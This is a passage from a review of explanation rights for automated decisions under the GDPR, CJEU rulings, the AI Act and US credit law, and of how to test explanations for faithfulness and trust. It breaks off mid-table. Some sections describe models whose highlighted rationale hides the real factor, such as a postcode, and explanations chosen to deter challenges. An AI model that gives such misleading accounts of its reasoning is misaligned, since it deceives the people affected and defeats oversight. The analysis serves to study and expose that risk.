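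Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR contains only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision. The company could tell all applicants in advance that its model scores letters for qualifications and continuity of employment, but it would have to wait until after the decision to tell one applicant that her letter scored 0.31, mainly because of her career gap. The difference almost disappears for a simple model that the company discloses in full, because an applicant who has the ten-line checklist can work out her own result before she applies.

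Wachter and colleagues rejected three possible legal bases for a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Article 22(3) does not list an explanation among its safeguards, and Wachter and colleagues argued that legislators left it out deliberately. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed putting a right to explanation in the binding article. The Council, which represents the member states, suggested a recital instead, and the final text adopted that approach. The duties in Articles 13 and 14 arise before the decision, so they cannot cover the reasons for it.

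The right of access in Article 15 posed a harder problem for them, because a person can use it after the decision. They relied partly on the wording, since "envisaged consequences" refers to the future and the German version refers to intended effects. They also pointed out that the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, already gave people a right to know the logic of automated processing, and that most member states had limited it to general information. But they conceded that the wording alone could not settle the matter, and that courts might one day add a right to explanation to the safeguards.

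In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) objected that both papers had neglected the most relevant phrase, "meaningful information about the logic involved". They argued that a right to such information is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. The information must be meaningful to the data subject, who is presumably not an engineer, and they proposed to judge it by what it enables her to do. At a minimum, it should help her understand the decision well enough to exercise her rights, such as by determining whether she has a discrimination claim.

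They acknowledged that explanations may also have value in themselves, because people want some control over their lives. But they thought this aim was too vague to determine how much a company must disclose, and that it would be outweighed by concrete interests such as trade secrets. They also warned against prescribing a method. Requiring every explanation to list the principal factors might exclude neural networks that developers could usefully explain in another way. If no method could give people the information the law demands, however, companies would have to do without the technology.

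Their test makes the distinction between general and specific explanations less important. If the company tells the applicant only that its model uses continuity of employment, she cannot find out whether the model wrongly counted her parental leave as unemployment. She needs information about her own case to contest the rejection.

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, doubted that a right to explanation was the correct remedy, whether or not it existed. They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to erasure, certification, and the impact assessments that controllers must carry out before risky processing. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, added that individual privacy rights have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average person. Open Rights Group's *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR* calls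 the danger a "transparency fallacy", in which people gain an illusion of control instead of a practical remedy.

The hiring example supports part of this criticism. Each rejected applicant would have to know about her right, request an explanation, understand it and then contest the decision. A regulator that tested the model once for a penalty on career gaps could protect all of them, including those who would never ask. But such a test finds general patterns, so it would probably not reveal that the model had misread the dates in one letter, an error the applicant would notice at once.

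Edwards and Veale also examined newer explanation rights in French administrative law. When a French authority bases a decision about someone on an algorithm, that person can ask how much the algorithm contributed, which data it processed, and which parameters it applied to their case. This applies even if the decision was not fully automated. These rules bind public authorities, so they would not help someone rejected by a private company.

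### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

National courts can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what an EU law means. The CJEU's answer binds the national courts, but they decide the dispute themselves. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*, concerned a German company of that name. The company calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses.

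A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

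If the CJEU had accepted this argument, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, because it had decided nothing, and a bank generally does not know how a score was calculated. The CJEU instead treated the score itself as a decision. It held that Article 22(1) applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The term "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, according to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

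The CJEU also resolved an ambiguity that Wachter and colleagues had pointed out. Article 22 could have meant either that people may object to automated decisions or that controllers may not make them. The CJEU held that it prohibits them in principle, even if nobody complains. A company must therefore fall under one of the three exceptions before it lets a model reject applicants.

The ruling could also affect hiring. If an outside firm scores the 400 letters using its own model and data, and the recruiter turns down nearly everyone with a low score, then by the CJEU's reasoning the score would itself be a decision, and the firm would have to explain it. If the firm only processes the letters on the company's instructions, the company remains the controller and would have to explain the score.

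The CJEU's reasoning depended on the lender drawing "strongly" on the score, so Article 22 probably wouldn't cover a recruiter who often invites low-scoring applicants after reading their letters. The case also involved three parties, which might have left no one with a duty to explain. If the company scores the letters itself, there is no such gap, and a court may look more closely at the recruiter's part. Draft guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, which Selbst and Powles quote, say that her oversight must be more than a token gesture and that she must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A recruiter who approves 400 rejections unread may well have both, but her oversight would still be a token gesture.

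### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the content of the explanation

In its judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU considered what the controller has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret.

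In October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had violated Article 15(1)(h). The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not enable her to understand how it had arrived at her score. She tried to enforce the ruling, but the City of Vienna refused on the ground that the agency had told her enough, although it had told her nothing more since the ruling. The information she did have also made no sense, because it showed a very good credit standing.

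A Vienna court then appointed an expert to determine what the agency should disclose. The expert concluded that the agency should disclose the data about CK it had used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

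The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". This right covers both how the automated mechanism works and the result in the person's own case. The judges derived it from the purpose of the article. People have the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, and they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles make a similar argument. The judges also drew on Recital 71, but only to interpret a binding article, which Wachter and colleagues had agreed is a proper use of a recital.

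The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the controller used them, though the release does not bind the court. A general description of credit scoring would not meet this standard, nor would a sensible reason that had no influence on the score. The words "actually applied" bring the law close to the technical requirement of faithfulness. If the equal weighting the agency described led to one result and its real assessment of CK led to another, the agency has to explain the difference.

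The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The CJEU held that a controller does not satisfy this requirement by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself, and a company could not meet its duty by publishing the weights of a neural network. But a controller must still explain a system even if it is complex.

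The judges suggested that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation contains this kind of information. For example, the company might tell the job applicant that the model would have invited her if her career gap had been shorter than a year. The judgment allows national courts to accept such an explanation but does not require controllers to provide one. It also leaves some doubt about whether a single counterfactual is enough. The applicant is entitled to know which of her data the model used, but the statement about her career gap would not show that it had also used her postcode.

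The CJEU held that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule. CK may therefore never see the whole formula, but a court or authority can compare it with what the agency told her. That comparison matters because the Vienna court had worried that a company could give false information and nobody would find out.

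These two rulings largely settled whether the right exists, but they did less to answer Edwards and Veale's objection. Few people would pursue a case over a phone contract of €10 a month for as long as CK did. More than five years passed between the federal court's decision in her favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the Vienna court then still had to apply the judgment to her case.

In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which controllers may make them. The situations are much the same as today's exceptions, but the new text would make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Companies could then justify automated rejections more easily. The change to Article 22 would not remove the right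 to meaningful information about an automated decision. Unless and until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, the current text applies as the CJEU has interpreted it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

An applicant may get little from the GDPR's right to explanation if the recruiter read her letter carefully and treated the model's score as one consideration among several. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is meant for decisions of this kind. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which the European Commission publishes, gives a person a right to an explanation under these conditions:

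- A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, has made a decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the act, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

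Annex III classifies systems by their use. The high-risk uses include screening job applications, assessing students, evaluating people's creditworthiness and helping authorities examine asylum claims. The same language model could therefore be high-risk when a company uses it to screen applicants but not when the company uses it to translate a brochure. Automated essay scoring, an example from Liu, Yin and Wang, could fall under Annex III if a school used the scores to assess its pupils, but their ratings of product reviews would not.

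The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention the logic of the model. The company might explain that a model scored all 400 letters, that the recruiter read the 100 highest-scoring letters in full and skimmed the others, and that she rejected this applicant because she lacked recent experience. If that was the recruiter's own reason, she could give it without knowing how the model works.

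The duty is harder to interpret if she simply followed the score. The score would then be the main element of the decision, and an explanation that gave only the score would tell the applicant very little. The article does not explicitly require the company to give the reasons behind the score, though a court might. The company might not know those reasons, because, like the bank in the SCHUFA case, it may have bought the score from a firm that keeps its method secret.

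Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide a right to explanation elsewhere. The GDPR provides one for fully automated decisions, and under the SCHUFA ruling this may include cases where a lender or employer draws strongly on an automated score. Article 86 therefore mainly covers decisions that the score influenced but did not determine. Other laws may also create exceptions to Article 86.

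It is uncertain whether people can already use this right. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a later chapter than these duties, in a section on remedies, and the AI Act Service Desk, which marks the passages that the amending law changed, has not marked it. This suggests that the right has applied since August 2026.

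A company could also argue for the later date. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the chapter on those systems. If the postponement covers those rules too, the company could say that it does not yet use any high-risk system in the legal sense. Neither Article 86 nor the Commission's summary of it gives a date, so the question remains open.

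Even if the right already applies, it may be difficult to use before December 2027. The postponed chapter requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and requires developers to give deployers information about how to interpret the system's output. Until these duties apply, an applicant may not know to ask for an explanation, and the company may not be able to give her one.

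### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application (12 CFR 1002.9). If it refuses credit, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them.

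The reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones. A lender may not merely tell the applicant that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary on the regulation adds that a lender using a scoring system must choose the reasons from the factors it scored, and may not leave out a principal reason. Under the commentary, the lender must disclose the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to her ability to repay. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against her. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

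This duty is narrower than the one in the GDPR but more definite. A short list of the factors that lowered the score has roughly the right form. For a model that reads text, word highlighting could supply that list, if the highlighted words really were the principal reasons. An applicant who received the list would know what had counted against her, but not necessarily how the lender had combined the factors or what change would have led to a different result.

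In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the view that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The Bureau also cautioned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that relies on them must be able to check that they are accurate. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on its sample form if that was not the real reason.

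Lenders cannot assume that such guidance remains in force, because the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. But the regulation itself requires specific principal reasons and contains no exception for complex models, so a lender that uses a neural network has to give those reasons whether or not the circulars are in force.

### Which language systems the provisions cover

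| Provision | Trigger | Who owes the duty | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 13(2)(f) | The controller collects data from the person for a solely automated decision with significant effects | Controller, at the time of collection | The existence of automated decision-making, meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and envisaged consequences |
| GDPR, Article 14(2)(g) | As above, but the data come from another source | Controller, within a month at the latest | As under Article 13(2)(f) |
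| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks about such a decision | Controller, which can be a scoring agency if others draw strongly on its score | The same information, including an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The controller makes such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent | Controller | Human intervention and a chance to express a view and contest the decision; no explanation in the text |
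| GDPR, Recital 71 | None of its own; courts use it to interpret the articles | Nobody directly | An explanation of the decision reached |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of an Annex III system, except for critical infrastructure, where no other EU law provides the right | Deployer | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
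| Regulation B, 12 CFR 1002.9 | A refusal of credit or another adverse decision about it | Lender | The specific principal reasons |

Many language systems fall outside all of these provisions, because nobody uses them to make significant decisions about individual people. Examples include most systems that translate documents, summarise reports, sort product reviews or suggest the next word in an email. The classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues used to sort messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" would also fall outside them. Developers may have good reasons to explain such systems, but these laws are not one of them.

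These laws also do not cover some systems that affect people's lives. If an American employer uses a language model to reject a job applicant in the United States, Regulation B does not apply, because it covers only credit, and neither, normally, do the European laws. In Europe, a company may use a model only to choose the order in which a recruiter reads application letters. If the recruiter reads them all with equal care, the company probably does not have to explain the order under the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act would apply only if the recruiter based the decision on the model's output. An applicant whose letter came last might suspect that the recruiter was tired by then, but would struggle to prove that the model contributed to the rejection.

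## How the two reasons become requirements that can be tested

An employer may want explanations of its model so that recruiters trust it, whether or not the law also entitles applicants to explanations. Developers need to know which properties to aim for and how to test for them, and these properties differ depending on whether the explanations are meant to build trust or to meet a legal duty.

### Requirements that follow from trust

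The recruiter's trust in the model's reasoning is warranted only if the explanation is faithful, because otherwise her trust could not change when the reasoning does. The explanation must also help her tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose the model proposes to invite or reject each of 100 applicants, 80 of its proposals are right, and overruling a wrong proposal always leads to the right decision.

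| What the recruiter sees | Right proposals she accepts (of 80) | Wrong proposals she accepts (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A persuasive explanation | 76 | 19 | 77 |
| An informative explanation | 68 | 4 | 84 |
| Nothing, because she approves every proposal unread | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of right decisions from 70 to 77, which would look like a success in a study that reported only this figure. But the recruiter now accepts 95% of both the right and the wrong proposals, so she no longer distinguishes between them. She would make more right decisions by approving every proposal unread. The informative explanation changes which proposals she accepts, but hardly changes how many (72 instead of 70).

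Neither requirement guarantees the other. Random highlighting that looks sensible only when the model is right would help the recruiter without being faithful. A faithful explanation may make no difference to what people do. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, point out that someone might read an explanation of why a claim is misleading, rate it as plausible and faithful, and still share the claim on social media.

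### Requirements that follow from the law

The legal argument leads to three requirements. The explanation must describe what the system actually did, which the CJEU made explicit in 2025. The person affected must be able to understand the explanation. It must also let her challenge the result, which according to *The explanation dialogues* (2025) requires her to understand both how the model works and why it reached this decision.

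Lipton had already proposed two conditions for a useful explanation under the EU's new rules. It should present clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions and offer a natural way to contest those propositions and change the decision if they are false. The applicant can't refute "Other applicants were a better fit," but "The model counted March 2023 to March 2025 as unemployment" is falsifiable because she can send proof that she was employed and on parental leave.

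Lipton's second condition depends on the company as well as on the explanation, because someone there has to read her proof, correct the dates and decide the case again. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) likewise describes explainability as giving a person the information they need, and redress mechanisms as letting them use it.

Lipton left open how anyone could prove that an explanation is correct "and not merely appeasing". The applicant can check the dates against her own history, but she has no access to the model, so she can't check whether they influenced it. An explanation could therefore cite facts that she knows are true but that played no part in her rejection.

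Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, looked at what American law demands when people have to explain their decisions. They concluded that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

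They argue that a company can usually answer these questions without opening the black box. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an examiner can change only the applicant's race and run the model again, so the company need not reveal its trade secrets. The explanation should also remain valid under small changes. If a lender names low income as the deciding factor and the borrower's income rises, she can reasonably expect a different decision.

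Changing one factor alone is harder in text than in a form. An examiner can change the income entered on a loan form, but removing a career gap from a letter requires rewriting several sentences, which may also change the letter's tone or length. Doshi-Velez and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with photographs, where a test for gender bias would need a second face that differs from the first only in gender.

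Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI*, read the GDPR as requiring descriptive explanations of the system and its possible effects, causal explanations of the decision, and justifications that refer to what the rules permit or forbid. Word highlighting is at best a causal explanation. It might show an applicant that the gap in her employment history counted against her, but not whether the company was allowed to count it.

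*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives five purposes of explanation from legal requirements. One is to let individuals challenge decisions, and another is to help the people who oversee a system evaluate its individual results. The latter overlaps with the argument from trust, because a recruiter who oversees the model also has to recognise its mistakes.

### Why faithfulness needs a test of its own

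Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to state whether they are assessing faithfulness or plausibility and to choose a method that suits it. Their guidelines rule out three ways of measuring faithfulness:

- **Asking people whether an explanation is good.** People can't judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. If they understood the model well enough for that, they would not need the explanation. Their approval measures plausibility.
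- **Comparing the explanation with words that people marked as important.** People mark the words that ought to decide the case. If recruiters mark "career gap" and the model relied on the postcode, the faithful highlighting gets the worst score.
- **Measuring how well people perform with the explanation.** Better performance may only mean that explanations look more convincing when the model is right, as with the random highlighting.

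*LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) measures the faithfulness and plausibility of explanations written by language models and merges them into one trustworthiness score. A hospital that saw only a middling score could not tell whether the explanations were faithful but unconvincing or convincing but unfaithful.

Researchers can avoid human opinion by testing the model itself, but they then have to assume something about what its reasoning is. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions in earlier work, which they set out without vouching for them:

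1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method that gives very different explanations for two nearly identical letters with the same result is then unfaithful.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the highest-scoring words should then change the result, and deleting the lowest-scoring words should not.

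All three assumptions can be false. Two hiring models might reject the same people, one for career gaps and the other for outdated qualifications, if the same applicants have both. Rudin raised this kind of objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS. The third assumption is false for a model that penalises a gap only when the letter doesn't mention parental leave. An explanation may therefore fail a test because the test's assumption is false, and passing shows only that the test found no counterexample.

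Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is unproductive to keep using counterexamples to prove methods unfaithful. Like Rudin, they expect any simplified account of a model to be wrong somewhere. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness so they can tell when a method is faithful enough to use.

The faithfulness of an explanation method can be judged separately for each model and task. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for job applications. Faithfulness can also be judged by input, since a method might work for letters that contain the words "career gap" and fail for letters that only imply a gap.

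A recruiter who reads hundreds of explanations may be content with a method that is usually accurate, but an applicant receives only one and needs to know whether it is accurate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a system to be explainable for a certain proportion of cases or in certain contexts. Developers could then use more complex logic for the remaining cases, but the people in those cases would have no explanation they could rely on.

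Highlighting can also meet the usual definition of faithfulness and still hide how the decision was made. In some systems, a selector picks out words and a predictor decides from those words alone. Researchers generally accept such highlighting as faithful because the predictor provably received nothing else. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes how the selector could make the decision itself. In its invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it was trained to imitate human highlighting, and people avoid giving such a reason. It therefore passes on only the word "disappointed", and the predictor classifies the review as negative. If the review had said "Hawaii" instead of "Iran", the result would have been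 positive.

A selector in a hiring model could likewise react to a postcode but pass along "career gap". The paper's remedy is to let the model decide on the full text first, then look for words that lead the same model to the same decision. The highlighted words are then real evidence for the decision, but not a complete list of what influenced it.

### Three levels of evaluation

A test of faithfulness does not show whether an explanation is useful to anyone. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

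Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. In hiring, recruiters would screen actual letters with and without explanations, and researchers would count the recruiters' mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people wrote for the same purpose. Success at this level is strong evidence because the experiment directly tests what the explanation is for. It is also expensive, and the researchers would have to know which hiring decisions were right.

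Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks, so researchers can recruit more participants at lower cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples:

- People choose the better of two explanations. This measures what they prefer, which is close to plausibility.
- People see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. They call this forward simulation, and it is a form of the prediction test. It can show that the explanation contains information about the model, but a written reason that gives away the result would pass without revealing anything about how the model reached it.
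- People see an input, an explanation and an output, and work out what would have to change to produce a different output. This is the closest of the three to the applicant's problem.

These tasks suit general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand best under time pressure. They don't show that a recruiter with thirty seconds for each letter would make better decisions.

In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers use a formal measure, such as the number of features in an explanation, as a stand-in for quality, without human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when experiments with people have validated the type of model or measure. It may also be appropriate when a method is immature or such experiments would be unethical. Researchers can use it to show that one method scores better than another, but not that the score matters to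 people.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses the same three categories but describes functionally grounded evaluation as a check on how well an explanation reflects the model, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim treat automatic tests as a substitute for experiments with people. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness. These last two positions are compatible, because an automatic test can be the best evidence that an explanation is accurate and still be poor evidence that it is useful.

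Doshi-Velez and Kim's main advice is to match the evaluation to the claim. A developer who claims that highlighting helps recruiters should test it on recruiters, or on people doing a closely related task.

### Testing the "career gap" explanation

The table below lists a suitable test for each requirement. The first row covers acceptance only for comparison, since neither argument justifies seeking it for its own sake.

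| Purpose | Required property | Test | What a pass would not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Plausibility | Ask people whether the explanation convinces them | That it is faithful, or that the output is right |
| Warranted trust | Faithfulness | Change the parts of the input that the explanation identifies and run the model again | That the reason is a good one, or that nothing else mattered |
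| Warranted trust | Help in telling right outputs from wrong ones | Let users do the task with and without explanations, and count right and wrong outputs they accept | That the explanation is faithful |
| Legal explanation | Accuracy about what the system actually did | Let an examiner compare the explanation with the stored data and the model | That the decision was lawful |
| Legal explanation | Intelligibility to the person affected | Ask such people which data counted and how | That what they understood is true |
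| Legal explanation | Contestability | Plant errors in test cases and see whether people can find them and get them corrected | That people would use the procedure in real life |

An explanation can pass several of these tests and still leave out something important. Suppose the model rejects an applicant only if she has a career gap and lives in a certain postcode district. The company tells her that she would have been invited without the gap. This is true, and anyone can confirm it by removing the gap and running the model again. The recruiter finds the explanation convincing, and the applicant understands it. But she would also have been invited with a different postcode, and if most people in her district belong to an ethnic minority, the postcode is the factor she has most reason to challenge.

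Asking why two similar cases got different decisions would expose the omission. An applicant with the same gap and a different postcode would have received an invitation. The rejected applicant is unlikely to know of such a person, but an examiner with access to the model can create the comparison by changing the postcode in her address.

Suppose instead that the model's decision depends only on the career gap. Red highlighting on "career gap" is now faithful, but it appears on the letters of both good and bad accountants. A recruiter who believes that gaps matter will approve all these rejections, including the wrong ones, so the highlighting doesn't help the recruiter find the model's mistakes.

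It may also fail the applicant. If the model misread her dates and treated a two-month gap as two years, the red words are still faithful, but they don't reveal the mistake. She could find it if the company told her the length of the gap the model had used.

A good score for a method does not show that a particular explanation meets the legal standard. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) matches provisions of the AI Act to properties such as faithfulness and robustness and ranks explanation methods accordingly. It cautions that the rankings alone do not guarantee compliance, because the scores depend on context and careful implementation.

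### Conflicts between the requirements

A complete explanation may be too long to understand. Sovrano and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for any explanation meant to suit everyone. An explanation short enough to be simple can't contain what every reader wants to know about a complex system, but a complete one makes each reader search hundreds of mostly irrelevant pages. The researchers propose interactive tools that let people explore the information and assemble their own explanation. Such tools would help an applicant who wants to check her dates, but an applicant who doesn't suspect that her postcode mattered may never look for it.

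The right length also depends on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim name time and expertise among the factors that probably determine what kind of explanation people need. The recruiter knows the job but has only seconds for each letter, so a few coloured words might be suitable. The applicant may have weeks but know nothing about machine learning, so a page of plain sentences would serve her better.

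A deeper conflict arises when the providers and recipients of an explanation want different things. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative from adversarial situations in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A developer looking for faults in her own model wants the most revealing explanation she can get. A bank that has refused a loan expects the customer to use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to choose one that makes the decision hard to contest. Post-hoc methods let it choose, because many different explanations may fit the same decision. In the postcode example, the company can mention the gap, the postcode or both, and every version is true.

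Bordt and colleagues doubt that testing can solve this. An examiner with little access can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, while one with enough access to do more could test the decisions directly and would no longer need the explanation. They conclude that anyone unwilling to leave the company this discretion should forbid black-box models and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

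Doshi-Velez and colleagues are more hopeful. They would treat the system that produces explanations as separate from the model, which would let other firms specialise in building it and let regulators measure how often it agrees with the model. They also argue that tests of decisions cannot replace explanations, because statistics can show that a lender approves more loans for men than for similar women, but not who was at fault in a particular case. A rejected applicant therefore still needs an explanation of her own rejection, and someone other than the lender must be able to check it.

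Such checks can conflict with privacy. Deleting old applications protects applicants, but an examiner can reconstruct a decision only if the company has kept the letter and the model's output. Testing whether a postcode stands in for ethnic origin also requires data on applicants' ethnic origin. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that companies must collect such data, and want regulation to limit its use to checking the system.

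## Experiments on trust and reliance

To find out whether an explanation persuades a recruiter and whether it improves her decisions, researchers have to watch people use explanations and measure the two effects separately.

### How closely trust follows explainability

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, examined the common assumption that explainability raises trust. They pooled the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between the explainability of AI systems and users' trust. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is not its only or main source.

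A meta-analysis like this can include only studies that measured trust and reported a figure usable as a correlation. If researchers who find no relation publish less often, the average correlation is too high. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because people who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand. The correlation also does not account for whether the systems deserved the trust. An explanation that made people trust a bad classifier would raise the average, while the husky experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues would lower it, even though trust fell there because the explanations exposed a fault, as they should.

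Recent experiments differ in their findings on trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) paired visual explanations of an AI system with text written by a language model, and average rated trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in an LLM's answers about scholarly papers to evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the LLM less than they did with an ordinary interface, by a little under half a standard deviation, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. One explanation in the paper is that the interface raised trust among users who valued being able to verify claims and lowered it among users who saw the LLM's errors. Several participants also edited little because they were short of time.

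### Trust ratings as a measure of success

Developers of explanation methods for NLP have nevertheless treated higher trust ratings as a success. In *SELFEXPLAIN*, Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) built a text classifier that explains its output with phrases from the input and related phrases from its training data. They showed 14 computer science graduate students the classifier's predictions for 50 sentences from film reviews, with explanations from the new method and two older ones. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much trust each explanation instilled. The new method received the highest average rating, and Rajagopal and colleagues concluded that people find its explanations more trustworthy. They took the procedure from two earlier NLP papers.

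When several methods explain the same prediction, whether the prediction is right doesn't depend on the method, so a higher rating for one method can't mean that it led people to trust right predictions more and wrong ones less. The rating also doesn't show whether the phrases influenced the classifier. In one example, the classifier gave a positive label to a review that called a film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but also heart-warming. It presented "corny", "schmaltzy" and "of heart" as the most relevant phrases. A student might reasonably give this explanation a low rating, even if it accurately reports what influenced the classifier. In addition to collecting ratings, Rajagopal and colleagues ran a small prediction test.

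Explanations can raise trust even when they contain no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) studied explanations that have the form of a reason but no content, such as "We recommend this meal because our algorithm selected it." The term "placebic" comes from research by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people at a photocopier often let a stranger go first when the only reason given was that the stranger had to make copies. In the 2019 study, which used a meal recommendation program, participants who received empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who received real ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) also cites studies in which flawed or meaningless explanations increased trust and reliance.

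These results undermine the trust rating as a measure of success, because participants might give a higher rating merely because they were given a reason, whatever it said. Developers could check this by giving some participants an empty explanation. Rajagopal and colleagues compared their method only with other real methods, so their ratings can't show how much of the trust depended on the content of the explanations.

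*Trust Me on This* (2026) showed participants pairs of answers from systems that retrieve documents before writing a response. One answer in each pair was objectively better, but participants did not always trust it more. Some dismissed or overlooked the explanations when they felt confident about the topic.

Higher trust does not necessarily lead to better decisions either. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people made decisions with an AI system and could ask an assistant to explain its advice. Those who trusted the system more were more willing to abandon a wrong first answer when the advice was right, but they were also less likely to keep a right first answer when the advice was wrong. Trust did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

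### More right decisions with fewer errors caught

A merely persuasive explanation can help or harm, depending on how often the model is right. In an invented example, a model labels 100 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and a person checks each label, either accepting it or switching to the other one. Explanations raise the share of right labels she accepts from 70% to 90%, and the share of wrong labels she accepts from 50% to 75%.

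| | 80 labels right, no explanations | 80 labels right, explanations | 50 labels right, no explanations | 50 labels right, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
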